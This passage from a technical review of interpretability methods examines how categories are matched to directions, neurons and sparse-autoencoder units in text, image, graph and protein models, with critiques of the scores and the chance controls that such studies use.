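The loss on held-out entities was highest for the three broadest categories: person, organisation and country. It was lower for scientist, educational institution and countries in Europe, and small for theoretical physicist, German universities and colleges, and states of Germany. DeepWalk's vectors gave lower losses than LINE's.

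A likely reason is that broad categories are more varied. The pages of physicists and footballers link to very different parts of Wikipedia, and a single linear map has to cancel those differences while keeping whatever distinguishes people from everything else. Idahl and colleagues suggest that broad categories may need nonlinear subspaces. The result is more convincing because a narrow category has more levels above it and so has to meet larger margins m. But some of the narrow categories are tiny. Germany has 16 states, so the held-out fifth is about three entities. Idahl and colleagues also used the held-out loss to decide when to stop training, which makes that loss slightly optimistic.

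They ranked categories for two entities, Albert Einstein and Donald Trump. With both embeddings, the mean-based method already ranked Einstein's YAGO categories above the others. The gaps were small, and hardly visible with LINE, but projection widened them, most clearly with DeepWalk. The results for Trump were similar except for "Leaders of organizations", a label that YAGO doesn't give him. They take this as a sign that the embeddings contain knowledge that YAGO lacks.

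The wider gaps are weaker evidence than they look, because the loss rewards gaps directly. Each category also has its own projection, so distances in different projected spaces may not be comparable. The paper calls its evidence anecdotal and describes plans for a quantitative study with many more categories.

### Finding a cluster or creating one

A trained projection can create a cluster where there was none. Suppose 100 entities have linearly independent 128-dimensional vectors, and 20 of them, picked at random, are called a category. Some direction w gives w·x = 1 for those 20 and w·x = 0 for the other 80, because 100 independent linear equations in 128 unknowns have a solution. Projecting onto w places the whole random group on a single point.

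More data makes this harder, but only gradually. In d dimensions, a flat boundary can separate exactly half of all possible labellings of 2(d + 1) points in general position, which is 258 points for 128 dimensions.

Held-out members expose this kind of fit, because nothing about w would make it give a score near 1 to a new entity randomly assigned to the group. Idahl and colleagues did hold out members, but they did not report results for random groups, which are needed to judge whether a loss is lower than chance would produce. A control could use, for example, 100 random groups of the same size as the category and train a projection for each with the same method, margins and held-out share. This matters especially when comparing levels of the taxonomy, because a category with only three held-out entities can get a very low loss by chance.

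Like the negative examples, the random groups should come from nearby in the taxonomy. For example, twenty random physicists are a fairer comparison for twenty theoretical physicists than twenty random people from all of Wikipedia.

A real category can pass both tests because its members share a pattern that merely correlates with its definition. Portisch and Paulheim (2022), in *The DLCC Node Classification Benchmark for Analyzing Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, tested embeddings on classes with formal definitions, using a synthetic graph and DBpedia, a knowledge base extracted from Wikipedia. On DBpedia, classifiers often recognised a class from such patterns. Theoretical physicists, for example, might cluster only because many of their pages link to the page on quantum mechanics. Experimentalists who work on quantum mechanics would be the right negative examples for checking this.

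### Directions from text descriptions

Derrac and Schockaert (2015), in *Inducing semantic relations from conceptual spaces*, took names from text instead of a taxonomy. They built one space from reviews of 15,000 films, another from reviews of 330 wine varieties, and a third from Flickr photo tags for 1,383 types of place. They gave each entity a list of word weights and computed the angle between each pair of lists. Multidimensional scaling then turned the entities into points whose distances approximate these angles. As with GloVe, the individual coordinates have no particular meaning.

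To find directions that do, they worked in four steps:

1. For each frequent term (22,903 words and phrases for films), they trained a linear support vector machine to separate the entities whose text contains the term from the rest. Its weight vector became the term's direction.
2. They scored each direction with Cohen's kappa, (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_o is the share of entities classified correctly and p_e is the share expected by chance. Terms with a kappa of at least 0.5 became candidates.
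3. They selected the best candidate, then repeatedly added the one least similar to those already selected, until they had twice as many directions as dimensions.
4. They assigned the other terms with a kappa of at least 0.1 to the nearest selected direction and averaged each group.

One of the resulting film directions groups "scary" with "shivers", "chills" and "goosebumps". Such directions helped decision trees, which split on one feature at a time and so depend on the choice of axes. In the 200-dimensional wine space, replacing the original coordinates with named directions raised the average F1 for 14 wine categories from 0.315 to 0.432, although it also doubled the number of features available to the tree.

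Derrac and Schockaert then asked crowdworkers which of four terms best described how one popular film differed from another. Of the answers other than "I don't know", 36% were terms from one of the two methods based on directions. Half were terms from the Tag Genome, a supervised system built on tags people had given to films, and 6% were terms chosen from the word weights alone.

Some failures came from the name rather than the direction. For *Inception*, one method produced the name "second viewing", but the direction also included "enigmatic" and "a puzzle", which describe the film much better.

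None of the directions in the wine space exactly matched tannin, body or acidity, the properties one would most expect to find. Derrac and Schockaert call the 100-dimensional version under-constrained. If someone labelled a random half of the 330 wines and fitted a direction to those labels by least squares, its kappa on the same wines would be about 0.49, almost enough to pass the filter. For 15,000 films it would be about 0.07. A support vector machine would give somewhat different numbers, but Derrac and Schockaert apparently computed kappa on the entities they had trained on, so a high kappa for a wine term is weak evidence that its direction corresponds to a real property.

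Multidimensional scaling also limits how many entities a space can include, because it needs a distance for every pair, and 15,000 films make about 112 million pairs. Jameel and Schockaert could therefore apply it only to types with up to 10,000 entities. On 27 of their ranking problems, the directions in these spaces had an average held-out rank correlation of 0.101, compared with 0.218 in their own embeddings.

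### Later work on graph embeddings

More recent work on graphs returns to single coordinates and changes the training to make them readable. *Disentangled and Self-Explainable Node Representation Learning* (Piaggesi, Panisson and Khosla, 2024) starts from embeddings in which the dot product of two nodes' vectors predicts whether a link joins them. Each coordinate contributes one term to the dot product. The links to which a coordinate contributes more than its average form a subgraph that serves as the coordinate's explanation.

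Piaggesi and colleagues compared each coordinate's subgraph with the graph's known communities (densely linked groups of nodes) and recorded its best F1. DeepWalk's coordinates averaged between 0.28 and 0.60 on four real graphs. Its objective depends only on dot products, so there was little reason for its axes to line up with communities. The researchers added a training term that discourages different coordinates from relying on the same links, and one version of their model scored between 0.52 and 0.97. On a network of interacting proteins, though, adjusting DeepWalk's vectors after training worked better, scoring 0.57 against 0.52.

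*Generating Human Understandable Explanations for Node Embeddings* (2024) instead matches coordinates to simple features of a node, such as having many neighbours but few triangles, and changes the training objective to improve the match.

Both approaches explain a coordinate by the graph's structure. They may show that the coordinate stands for a tightly linked group of pages, but the name "theoretical physicist" would still have to come from a knowledge base. Neither provides the large test with knowledge-base categories that Idahl and colleagues had planned.

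## Naming the units a network already has

The methods so far start from a category and look for its place among the vectors. The reverse search starts from a unit, such as a neuron or one output of a sparse autoencoder, and looks for the category that describes it best. It has four steps:

1. Run labelled items through the network and record the unit's activation for each.
2. Choose a threshold that divides the items into active and inactive ones.
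3. Compare the active items with the members of every category, and keep the category with the best score.
4. Test that name on items that played no part in choosing it.

Step 3 involves no training, so it can't create a cluster the way a learned projection can. But it tests many categories, so the best match may be due to chance.

### Overlap with labelled image regions

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) applied this search to convolutional networks, image models in which each unit computes a map of activations over the picture. They merged several image collections into one, with labels for more than 1,000 objects, parts, materials, textures, colours and scenes. Most of these labels mark individual pixels.

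For each unit, they set the threshold so that 0.5% of all locations in the data set exceed it. They enlarged the activation map to the size of the image and compared the active region M with the region L labelled as a given category:

IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

This score is the intersection over union, with pixels summed over all images. A unit takes the name of its highest-scoring category if the score is above 0.04.

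That cutoff of 0.04 is well above chance, since a unit active at a random 0.5% of locations would score at most about 0.005, though it corresponds to an F1 of only 0.077. The cutoff also limits how broad a name can be. If a category covers more than about an eighth of the image area, a unit active at 0.5% of locations can't reach 0.04 even when all those locations lie inside the category, because 0.005/0.125 = 0.04.

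Bau and colleagues had people check the names for units in AlexNet, an early image network that they had trained to recognise scenes. They included only units that people could interpret. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the names, compared with 91% of descriptions written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the names, because the label set had too few colours and textures to describe what those units respond to.

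The researchers also rotated the last layer's 256 coordinates at random. The number of distinct categories with a matching unit fell by 80%, even though a network that undoes the rotation afterwards gives the same answers. De Varda and colleagues found only a slight advantage for the residual stream's own axes. Naming single coordinates therefore seems more promising in a convolutional network like this one, where a ReLU acts on each coordinate, than in the residual stream, where most researchers train a sparse autoencoder first.

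### Concept induction

*On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024) replaced the short list of labels with a hierarchy of about 2 million classes from Wikipedia. Its method, concept induction, comes from formal logic. It takes positive examples, negative examples and an ontology, and searches for a class that contains the positives and excludes the negatives. The class can be a combination, such as "mountain and bushes".

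Researchers trained a network to sort photographs into ten kinds of scene, including kitchens and streets, and examined the 64 neurons of a late layer. For each neuron, the positives were images that produced at least 80% of its maximum activation, and the negatives were those that produced at most 20%. Each image came with a list of the objects in it, which they linked to Wikipedia classes with the same names. A program then looked for the class with the highest coverage, the share of positives and negatives that the class sorts correctly.

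The name for neuron 1 was "crosswalk". In a test of that name, 165 of 186 Google Images results for crosswalks (89%) activated the neuron, compared with 29% of the pictures retrieved for other neurons' names. A name counted as confirmed if at least 80% of its pictures activated the neuron, and 20 of the 50 neurons that were ever active met this threshold.

Coverage barely predicted which names would fail. It was between 0.961 and 1.000 for all 50 neurons. Neuron 60 had 0.999 coverage for "paper towels and jar", yet none of the 87 new pictures activated it. Coverage is a form of accuracy, so it is a poor test of a name when negatives far outnumber positives, as they usually do here.

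The confirmation rule is lenient too, because it uses only pictures of the named category. Neuron 43 was confirmed as "central reservation", the strip between two carriageways. It activated for 96% of the pictures in that category, but also for 85% of the others. Of the 20 confirmed neurons, 13 activated for more than half of the other pictures. In a follow-up test on more pictures, activation was significantly stronger for the named category in 19 of the 20 cases. This establishes an association but falls well short of showing that the neuron is specific to the category.

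### Annotations in protein models

Protein databases are unusually good sources of labels because they record what individual parts of a protein do. A protein language model processes a chain of amino acids as a text model processes words, computing a hidden state for each position. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders with 10,240 units on each layer of ESM-2, a small model whose hidden states have 320 coordinates. They compared the units with 433 categories from Swiss-Prot, an expert-reviewed database that marks features such as binding sites and domains (distinct functional regions).

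They tried five activation thresholds for each pair of unit and category and kept the threshold with the best F1. They counted a pair as a match if its F1 was above 0.5 on 25,000 proteins and again on another 25,000.

Recall counted per amino acid is low for a unit that marks only a small part of each domain, even if it finds every domain. One unit was active at two positions in every tyrosine recombinase domain and nowhere else, so its precision was perfect, but its recall was 0.011 because these domains are hundreds of amino acids long. Simon and Zou instead counted a domain as found if the unit was active anywhere inside it, which raised the recall to 1. This is reasonable for finding domains, but the name "tyrosine recombinase domain" covers more than the two positions where the unit is active.

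With this score, as many as 2,548 units in a layer matched a category, covering 143 categories. Among the model's original coordinates, at most 46 in a layer matched, covering 15 categories.

*RumiFold* (2026) applies a much larger vocabulary to a language model that predicts protein structure and function. It compares 16,384 autoencoder units with 562 categories for single positions and 8,714 for whole proteins, including Gene Ontology terms. This comparison named 13.7% of the units. Most of the named units detect a protein family or domain, and only about one in a hundred detects a particular kind of position, such as the histidines that bind ubiquinone (F1 0.96).

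A model can have a higher share of named units but have units for fewer categories. In an autoencoder trained on RumiFold's input vectors, which come from another protein model, 21.3% of the units had names, but only 7 of 69 kinds of active site had a dedicated unit, compared with 19 for RumiFold itself. Many of the autoencoder's named units detect protein families instead.

### Choosing the level

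A taxonomy offers several true names for the same unit. Suppose a unit is active for 200 of 10,000 items. It is active for 180 of the 400 dogs, 195 of the 1,000 mammals (including the dogs) and 200 of the 2,000 animals (including the mammals).

| Name | Precision | Recall | F1 | IoU | Coverage of all 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.98 |
| Mammal | 0.975 | 0.195 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.92 |
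| Animal | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.82 |

Precision selects "animal", while the other scores select "dog". Precision can never fall on the way up a taxonomy, because a higher category contains everything below it. "Entity" would therefore score at least as high as "animal", so precision alone cannot be used to choose a level.

F1 favours categories about as large as the active set. With 200 active items and 1,000 mammals, the highest possible F1 is 2 × 200/(200 + 1,000) = 0.33, so "mammal" ranks below "dog" even though its score is close to that maximum. A lower activation threshold can reverse the ranking. If it made 900 items active, including 390 dogs and 880 mammals, "dog" would still score 0.60 but "mammal" would score 0.93. IoU always ranks names in the same order as F1, so it has the same bias.

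Looking at the items each broader category adds is more informative. The unit is active for 45% of dogs, 2.5% of other mammals (15 of 600) and 0.5% of other animals (5 of 1,000). It is rarely active outside dogs, so "mammal" would be a misleading name even though 195 of the 200 items that activate it are mammals.

The unit stays inactive for 220 dogs, which is a reason to check the categories below "dog" in the taxonomy as well. If there were 190 hounds and 170 of them activated the unit, "hound" would have an F1 of 0.87.

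In Simon and Zou's data, three units matched the label for the beta barrels of TonB-dependent receptors, a family of barrel-shaped proteins in bacterial membranes, with F1 scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. The first unit is specific to that family, but the other two are also active for other beta barrels, so the broader label "beta barrel" would describe them better.

### Chance matches

RumiFold's units and categories form about 152 million pairs. Even if only one in a million unrelated pairs passed the test, there would be about 152 false matches. Testing names on held-out items removes many of them, but a control is needed to measure how many remain.

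*RumiFold* uses an untrained autoencoder of the same size as a baseline. A unit gets a name only if it predicts the category on held-out proteins better than the untrained autoencoder does. By this rule, 1.1% of untrained units would also get a name. If trained units got spurious names at the same rate, about one name in twelve would be wrong.

Simon and Zou tested whether the matches come from the data rather than from anything the protein model learned. They shuffled the model's weights and trained new autoencoders on the shuffled model. Hundreds of units tracked single types of amino acid, but none matched a more complex Swiss-Prot category.

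A third control shuffles the activations. In *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026) tried to predict where units of the same small ESM-2 model are active, mainly from the local shape of the protein. For each unit, they shuffled the active positions within each protein 100 times and compared the real score with the shuffled ones. They also corrected for testing 10,240 units by limiting the expected share of false discoveries to 5%.

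In the fourth layer, 93% of units passed for shape, but 82% of those scored below 0.3 on held-out proteins, where 1 is perfect and chance is about 0.01. With so much data, even weak associations are statistically significant, and many of them would make poor names. A report of named units should give each match's strength as well as its significance.

### Names that change with the data

We can only observe how a unit responds to the items in the data set. Bau and colleagues' method named one AlexNet unit "crosswalk", while a person described it as detecting horizontal lines. Both descriptions often fit the same street scenes. If the method had used photographs of animals, it might well have named the same unit "zebra".

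In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in the language model BERT. The sentences that most strongly activated a neuron could suggest one clear pattern in one data set and a different pattern in another. A neuron's name is more reliable if it fits across several data sets and at moderate activations, since the top few examples may be a narrow sample.

The choice of vocabulary also affects which units can be named. Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, used concept induction with 338 measurements of texture, edges, colour and similar properties instead of object names. On held-out images, 27.4% of 48,013 neuron-measurement pairs passed their test, with rates of 40.2% in the middle layers and 12.0% in the deepest. In *Network Dissection*, by contrast, names fitted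 best in the last convolutional layer. The networks and tests differ, but the most likely explanation is that object names suit late layers while textures suit earlier ones. A layer with few named units may therefore need a different vocabulary.

Even a correct name becomes less reliable when its category is rare. Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, propose giving each name an error margin, the likelihood that an image activating the neuron belongs to the category. For neuron 1, which was active for 89% of crosswalk pictures and 29% of the others, that likelihood would be 75% if half of all images showed crosswalks, but 25% if one in ten did.

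### Splitting and absorption

Sometimes no single unit covers a category because several units share it. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, cite Chanin and colleagues' finding that this "feature splitting" appears as autoencoders get larger. Suppose four units are each active for a different 100 of the 400 dogs and for nothing else. Each has perfect precision but an F1 of 0.40, so with an F1 cutoff of 0.5 the autoencoder would seem to have no dog unit. Treated as a group, the four units have an F1 of 1.

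Units that share a label may each represent a meaningful part of the concept it names. Setlur and colleagues found four units with the same database label, "Histidine kinase/HSP90-like ATPase domain". On an example protein, each was active in a different part of the domain. The label is accurate for all four units but doesn't show how they differ.

Feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues named in 2024, is harder to notice. A unit for a general category mostly works, but it doesn't activate for cases that a more specific unit has taken over. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose a dog's hidden state is m + d, where m and d are perpendicular vectors of length 1, m stands for "mammal", and d stands for whatever distinguishes dogs. A mammal unit and a dog unit can reconstruct it with an activation of 1 each, so the penalty is 2. A single dog unit pointing along (m + d)/√2 can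 reconstruct it just as well with an activation of √2 ≈ 1.41, which reduces the penalty to 1.41. Training therefore favours leaving the mammal unit off whenever the dog unit is on.

If that happened for all 400 dogs among the 1,000 mammals, an otherwise perfect mammal unit would have a recall of 0.60 and an F1 of 0.75. The name "mammal" would pass most cutoffs even though the unit missed every dog. Recall calculated separately for each subcategory would be 0 for dogs and 1 for all other mammals. If the same number of misses were spread randomly across the mammals, recall would be about 0.60 in every subcategory.

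Muchane and colleagues change the autoencoder so that a specific unit can be active only when the general unit above it (its parent) is also active. In one case, units for "divorce" and "engagement" are below a unit for "marriage". This prevents a specific unit from being active in place of its parent, but another general unit could still replace the parent on some inputs.

### Taxonomy names and free-text names

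A name from a taxonomy comes with a list of members, so anyone can check the name item by item. Simon and Zou found a unit for a pattern called the Nudix box that was strongly active for one protein without that label in Swiss-Prot. Another database, InterPro, records the pattern in that protein, so the mismatch came from a missing label in Swiss-Prot. However, a taxonomy can only supply names it already contains, and Swiss-Prot categories fitted fewer than 20% of Simon and Zou's units.

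A language model can describe the rest. Simon and Zou gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet examples of proteins that activated each of 1,200 units to different degrees. Claude wrote a description of each unit, then used it to predict the unit's highest activation in other proteins. The median correlation with the true values was 0.72, and it hardly depended on how well the unit matched a Swiss-Prot category. But Claude also saw the new proteins' database entries, so the result depends on both the description and how well Claude applies it.

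Two more studies show how much the share of units that get a name depends on the naming rule. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) compares units from Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells, with the Gene Ontology and four other databases. In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), GPT-5 agents described every unit of a protein model's autoencoder.

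| Study | What a unit needs to count as named | Share named |
|---|---|---|
| *RumiFold* | Predicts a category better than an untrained autoencoder does | 13.7% |
| Simon and Zou | F1 above 0.5 with a Swiss-Prot category | Under 20% |
| *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* | At least one significant database annotation | 52.4% |
| Setlur and colleagues, fourth layer | A significant link to shape, sequence, position or a database label | 93.5% |
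| *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* | A description by GPT-5 | 100% |

The table can't rank the autoencoders because the models and vocabularies differ, but it does show why the share of named units means little without the naming rule. Full coverage in particular is weak evidence, because a language model can produce a description for almost anything. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, let GPT-4o-mini answer "Unlabelable" when a unit's top sentences have nothing clear in common. One unit they list is active for the football club Ajax, a ship called Ajax and the Greek hero. "The word Ajax" is an accurate free-text name for this unit, but a taxonomy of things has no useful category that covers all three.

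Language models also tend to name neurons at a different level, often choosing whole scenes. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues gave GPT-4 the lists of objects in each neuron's active and inactive images. GPT-4's names passed the 80% test for 27 neurons, compared with 20 for concept induction, but included only 14 distinct names, compared with 19 for concept induction. Most were scenes such as "Kitchen" or "Bathroom", and several were categories the network was trained to output. GPT-4 named neuron 1 "Street Scene", which did about as well as "crosswalk". The neuron activated for 92% of the "Street Scene" pictures and 30% of the others. These results don't show which name fits better, but testing the neuron on street scenes without crosswalks could.

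Free-text names are riskier when researchers use them to look up categories. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) matched 1,448 everyday categories to units of the language model Gemma by comparing each category's name with the units' machine-written descriptions. A search for "fox" consistently returned units for Fox News. Running sentences about foxes through the model and scoring the activations would have caught the mistake.

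The descriptions may also be wrong. O'Reilly, Jiménez-Ruiz and Weyde (2025), in *Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders*, turned ontology classes into short texts and ran them through Gemma in English and Chinese. For the class "Author", three units were active in both languages. Their automatic descriptions mention the token "Sant", numerical outputs and the token "N". Either these descriptions are poor, or the units respond to something the two texts share besides their subject, such as the stock phrases used to express the ontology. Rewriting the texts without those phrases would help show which explanation is right.

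## Building a representation whose coordinates are categories

If researchers train a network first and then look for names for its units, most units don't get a good one. Another group of methods starts from a list of categories and builds one coordinate for each, so every coordinate has a name from the outset. The table shows four such methods. Researchers developed them on older models, such as GloVe and BERT, so their scores are out of date. In newer systems, the list may still lack a category, and the named vector may still not match the model it is supposed to explain.

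| Method | Value of a coordinate | Source of the categories |
|---|---|---|
| Typing | Predicted probability that the entity belongs to the category | Wikipedia categories |
| Translation | Similarity between the item's vector and the vector of the category's name | Wikipedia's category graph |
| Anchoring | A learned number that training pushes up for the category's members | Roget's Thesaurus |
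| One classifier per category | Signed distance from the classifier's boundary | Facts in a knowledge base |

### Typing: one probability per category

Onoe and Durrett (2020), in *Interpretable Entity Representations through Large-Scale Typing*, train a model that takes the mention of an entity and the text around it. BERT turns this text into a hidden state h of 1,024 numbers. A matrix E with one row per category then gives the entity's vector

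t = σ(Eh), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) acts on each entry separately.

The loss for category j is −[y log tⱼ + (1 − y) log(1 − tⱼ)], where y is 1 if the entity belongs to the category and 0 if not. Training minimizes the sum of this loss over all categories and examples. The category names and labels come from Wikipedia, but each category is a separate yes-or-no decision, so the loss doesn't enforce any hierarchy among them, such as "physicist" implying "scientist".

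The labels come from hyperlinks. The linked words are the mention, and the categories of the linked page are its positive labels. Onoe and Durrett split compound categories to get more general ones and kept the 60,000 most frequent. Their dataset has 6 million examples.

Suppose a news report on a tennis match mentions "Washington", meaning the player MaliVai Washington. The model chooses between his Wikipedia article and the capital's by comparing vectors. The numbers here are invented, and the real vectors have 60,000 entries.

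| Category | Mention, as predicted | Mention, corrected | Tennis player | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Living people | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cities | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Capital districts | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| United States | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

The cosine similarity is 0.63 with the player and 0.91 with the city, so the model picks the city. Multiplying the mention's values by the city's, entry by entry, shows why. "United States" contributes 0.9 for both the city and the player, so the mistake comes from "cities" and "capital districts". Onoe and Durrett wrote a rule for this case that sets "tennis" and "living people" to 1 and a list of place categories to 0 if "tennis" occurs in the context and the mention is "Washington". In the example, this raises the similarity with the player to almost 1.00 and lowers the similarity with the city to 0.31.

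Eleven such rules raised development-set accuracy on this kind of task from 85.3% to 87.0%, but some of them look tailored to that set. One rule assumes that "Chicago" in a baseball report that mentions New York means the White Sox, which is wrong when the Cubs play the Mets.

On the test set, the named vectors identified 84.8% of the entities by cosine similarity alone. The best ordinary BERT vectors reached 74.8% with a trained classifier, but they lacked the named vectors' training on Wikipedia's categories. Systems trained specifically for the task reached about 95%. On a different task, deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the named vectors scored 80.2% and the best ordinary ones 81.5%. Removing most of the coordinates, and keeping only the 5,000 categories most useful for identifying entities, lowered the score by just 0.3 points.

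### Typing in biomedicine

In *Biomedical Interpretable Entity Representations*, Garcia-Olano, Onoe and colleagues (2021) linked the entities in 461,404 titles and abstracts on cancer drugs to UMLS, a medical ontology. They then followed links from UMLS to Wikipedia pages and used the pages' categories as the representation's 68,304 coordinates.

The vectors were tested by sorting mentions from cancer research into 16 classes, such as "cancer" and "organ". Each mention received the label of its nearest neighbour in the training data. By dot product, the named vectors scored 87.5% and the hidden states they were computed from scored 88.2%. By Euclidean distance, the named vectors scored higher, 86.8% to 85.5%, so naming the dimensions did little harm to classification in this test.

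The larger drawback is that the model has to stay unchanged. Fine-tuning all of it for the task raised accuracy to 96.0%, but then nothing ensures that the coordinates still represent the categories they are named after. *Intermediate Entity-based Sparse Interpretable Representation Learning* (2022) recovered part of that gain, reaching 91.9% with the named layer intact.

Some errors are easy to see, such as "Kalashnikov derivatives" and "carbines" appearing among the ten most probable categories for sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. Others show up only when one compares neighbours. For the mention "thyroid carcinomas", the neighbour selected using the named vectors was "thyroid", an organ. "Medullary thyroid carcinoma" would have given the right label, but its value for "thyroid cancer" was only 0.00001. The neighbour selected using the hidden states was "esophageal carcinomas", which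 has the right label but a value of 0.99994 for "thyroid cancer", so a correct answer does not guarantee that the coordinates behind it are correct.

### Translation into Wikipedia categories

Typing requires a large labelled data set. Simhi and Markovitch (2022), in *Interpreting Embedding Spaces by Conceptualization*, avoid this by running the name of each category through the model they want to explain. If x is the model's vector for a text and cᵢ its vector for the name of category i, the translated vector is

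(cos(x, c₁), …, cos(x, cₙ)).

When all vectors have length 1, this is the matrix product Mx, with the category vectors as the rows of M. For the sentence "This is now a very contagious virus", the highest coordinates were "viruses", "disease outbreaks" and "virus taxonomy".

Wikipedia's category graph has 37 categories one step below the root, 706 at two steps and 3,467 at three. Using a whole level would spend most coordinates on subjects the texts never touch. Simhi and Markovitch instead choose categories to suit a sample of the texts:

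1. Start with the 37 broadest categories.
2. Translate the sample texts and average the results.
3. Find the category with the highest average and add the best of its subcategories.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list reaches the chosen size, 768 in most of their tests.

A set of medical articles thus gets many coordinates for diseases and few for sport.

### Anchoring coordinates during training

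Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2018), in *Imparting Interpretability to Word Embeddings while Preserving Semantic Structure*, build the names in while the vectors are being learned. They took 300 groups of words from Roget's Thesaurus, which arranges English words in a tree by meaning, and assigned each group to one coordinate of a 300-dimensional GloVe space. For a word in group l with value x on coordinate l, they add k·g(x) to GloVe's loss, where k = 0.1 and

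g(x) = ½e⁻²ˣ if x < 0.5, and 1/(4ex) otherwise.

This penalty falls from 0.50 at x = 0 to 0.18 at x = 0.5 and 0.05 at x = 2, so it pushes low values up and has little effect on high ones. The context vectors get the same penalty. Rotating the space would change the penalty but not GloVe's own loss, so the axes are no longer arbitrary.

Only 16,242 of the 287,847 words in the vocabulary belong to a group, but GloVe's loss also moves related words along the same coordinates. For example, "mujahideen" ended up high on the coordinate for warfare without being in its group. Ambiguous words can bring in words unrelated to the category in the same way. The vocabulary is in lower case, which merges "polish" with "Polish", so "polish" brought "warsaw" and "kraków" onto the coordinate for taste.

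To test the names, Şenel and colleagues showed five people sets of five words, four with high values on a coordinate and one with a low value. The participants picked out the odd word 28% of the time with ordinary GloVe vectors and 71% with the anchored ones, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

This did almost no harm to performance. The average correlation with human judgements of word similarity rose from 0.552 to 0.579, and accuracy on analogies ("X is to Y as Z is to what?") rose from 71.0% to 71.2%, although it fell slightly on the grammatical ones. The anchored vectors also did better at classifying film reviews, but the paper gives two different scores for ordinary GloVe, so the gain could be about 1 point or about 6.

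Projecting the finished GloVe vectors onto the average vector of each thesaurus group was much more harmful. Şenel and colleagues found that the result was about as interpretable by one automatic score, but accuracy on semantic analogies fell from 79% to 12%. The projection probably keeps most of the information, but it stretches the space, which changes the angles that the analogy test depends on.

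### One classifier per fact

Jain, Domingues and colleagues present InterpretE in *Towards Interpretable Embeddings*. It starts from knowledge-graph embeddings, vectors trained to predict missing facts in a knowledge base, which often fail to group entities by class. Like Derrac and Schockaert's method, InterpretE trains one support vector machine per property, but its properties are facts such as "born in Europe" instead of words from reviews. The classifier's score for an entity's original vector x, w·x + b, becomes the entity's coordinate for that property, so two properties give a two-dimensional space in which both axes have names.

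Jain and colleagues compared the classifiers' predictions for entities held out of training with the facts in YAGO and Freebase. Agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) was 0.99 or higher for gender, 0.84–0.98 for major prizes won by scientists, and only 0.65–0.72 for film genres.

Jain and colleagues also measured how often an entity's ten nearest neighbours shared its properties. For film genres, this score rose from about 0.21 in the original spaces to between 0.72 and 0.81. A rise was almost inevitable, because the new space contains only the properties being scored. They did not test how well the new vectors predict missing facts, the task the originals were trained for, so the loss in performance is unknown. They intend the new vectors to complement the originals, not replace them.

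### How far a translation describes the original model

A translated vector can explain a model only if it leads to the same predictions, including the wrong ones. To test this, Simhi and Markovitch trained one classifier on the original vectors and another on the translated ones, and measured how often the two classifiers agreed. Comparing accuracies would not be enough, because two classifiers can both be right 80% of the time and agree on only 60% of cases.

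For random forests on seven sets of texts, kappa ranged from 0.58 to 0.95. Agreement was lowest on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of forum posts, where the two classifiers made the same prediction for 61% of posts. For the other 39%, the translation explains a prediction that the original classifier did not make. Accuracy on 20 Newsgroups also dropped from 68.0% to 56.4%, while on the other six sets it fell by at most 3.6 points.

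High agreement isn't enough either. Simhi and Markovitch imagine naming each original coordinate with a random English word. The predictions would match perfectly and every coordinate would be readable, but the names would be useless. Their own method is vulnerable to a similar problem. With 768 categories and 768-dimensional vectors, M is square, and if it is invertible, the translated vector keeps all the information in the original, whatever the coordinates are called.

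Three graduate students also tested the names. They saw only the three highest categories for each text and chose between two topics. The original classifier had misclassified about half the texts, so a student who always chose the true topic would have agreed with it only about half the time. The students' majority choice matched the random forest on 65–85% of texts and a simpler classifier on 75–82%. Each set had only about 20 texts, so chance could easily produce 65% agreement, but not 85%.

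One can check the translation of a single text in the original space. The top categories for "FC Barcelona" were about Spain and Catalonia in the SBERT model and mostly about sport in SRoBERTa. Consistent with these categories, SBERT's own vectors placed the phrase closer to "politics in Spain" than to an American football team, while SRoBERTa's placed it closer to the team.

### What the list lacks

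Simhi and Markovitch left out sentiment analysis because their category list has no suitable categories for it. Similarly, an InterpretE space with coordinates for gender and European birth has none for a person's profession.

Information without a category of its own can be encoded in the exact values of other coordinates. Suppose the only category is "plant", and a model gives the otter 0.01 and the heron 0.02. Both values mean "not a plant", but a classifier with a threshold of 0.015 could use them to tell mammals from birds. Anyone reading the coordinate's name would conclude that the classifier relied on how plant-like the animals are.

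This is known as leakage. Most of the research on it concerns concept bottleneck models, which first predict a set of named categories and then predict the answer from those alone. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) gives the example of deciding whether a digit is odd or even from the coordinates "4" and "5", in data that contain neither digit. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) used data sets designed so that the categories reveal nothing about the answer. Accuracy was high with the exact category values but fell to about 50% when they were rounded to 0 or 1. A gap like this suggests that the list lacks categories the task needs.

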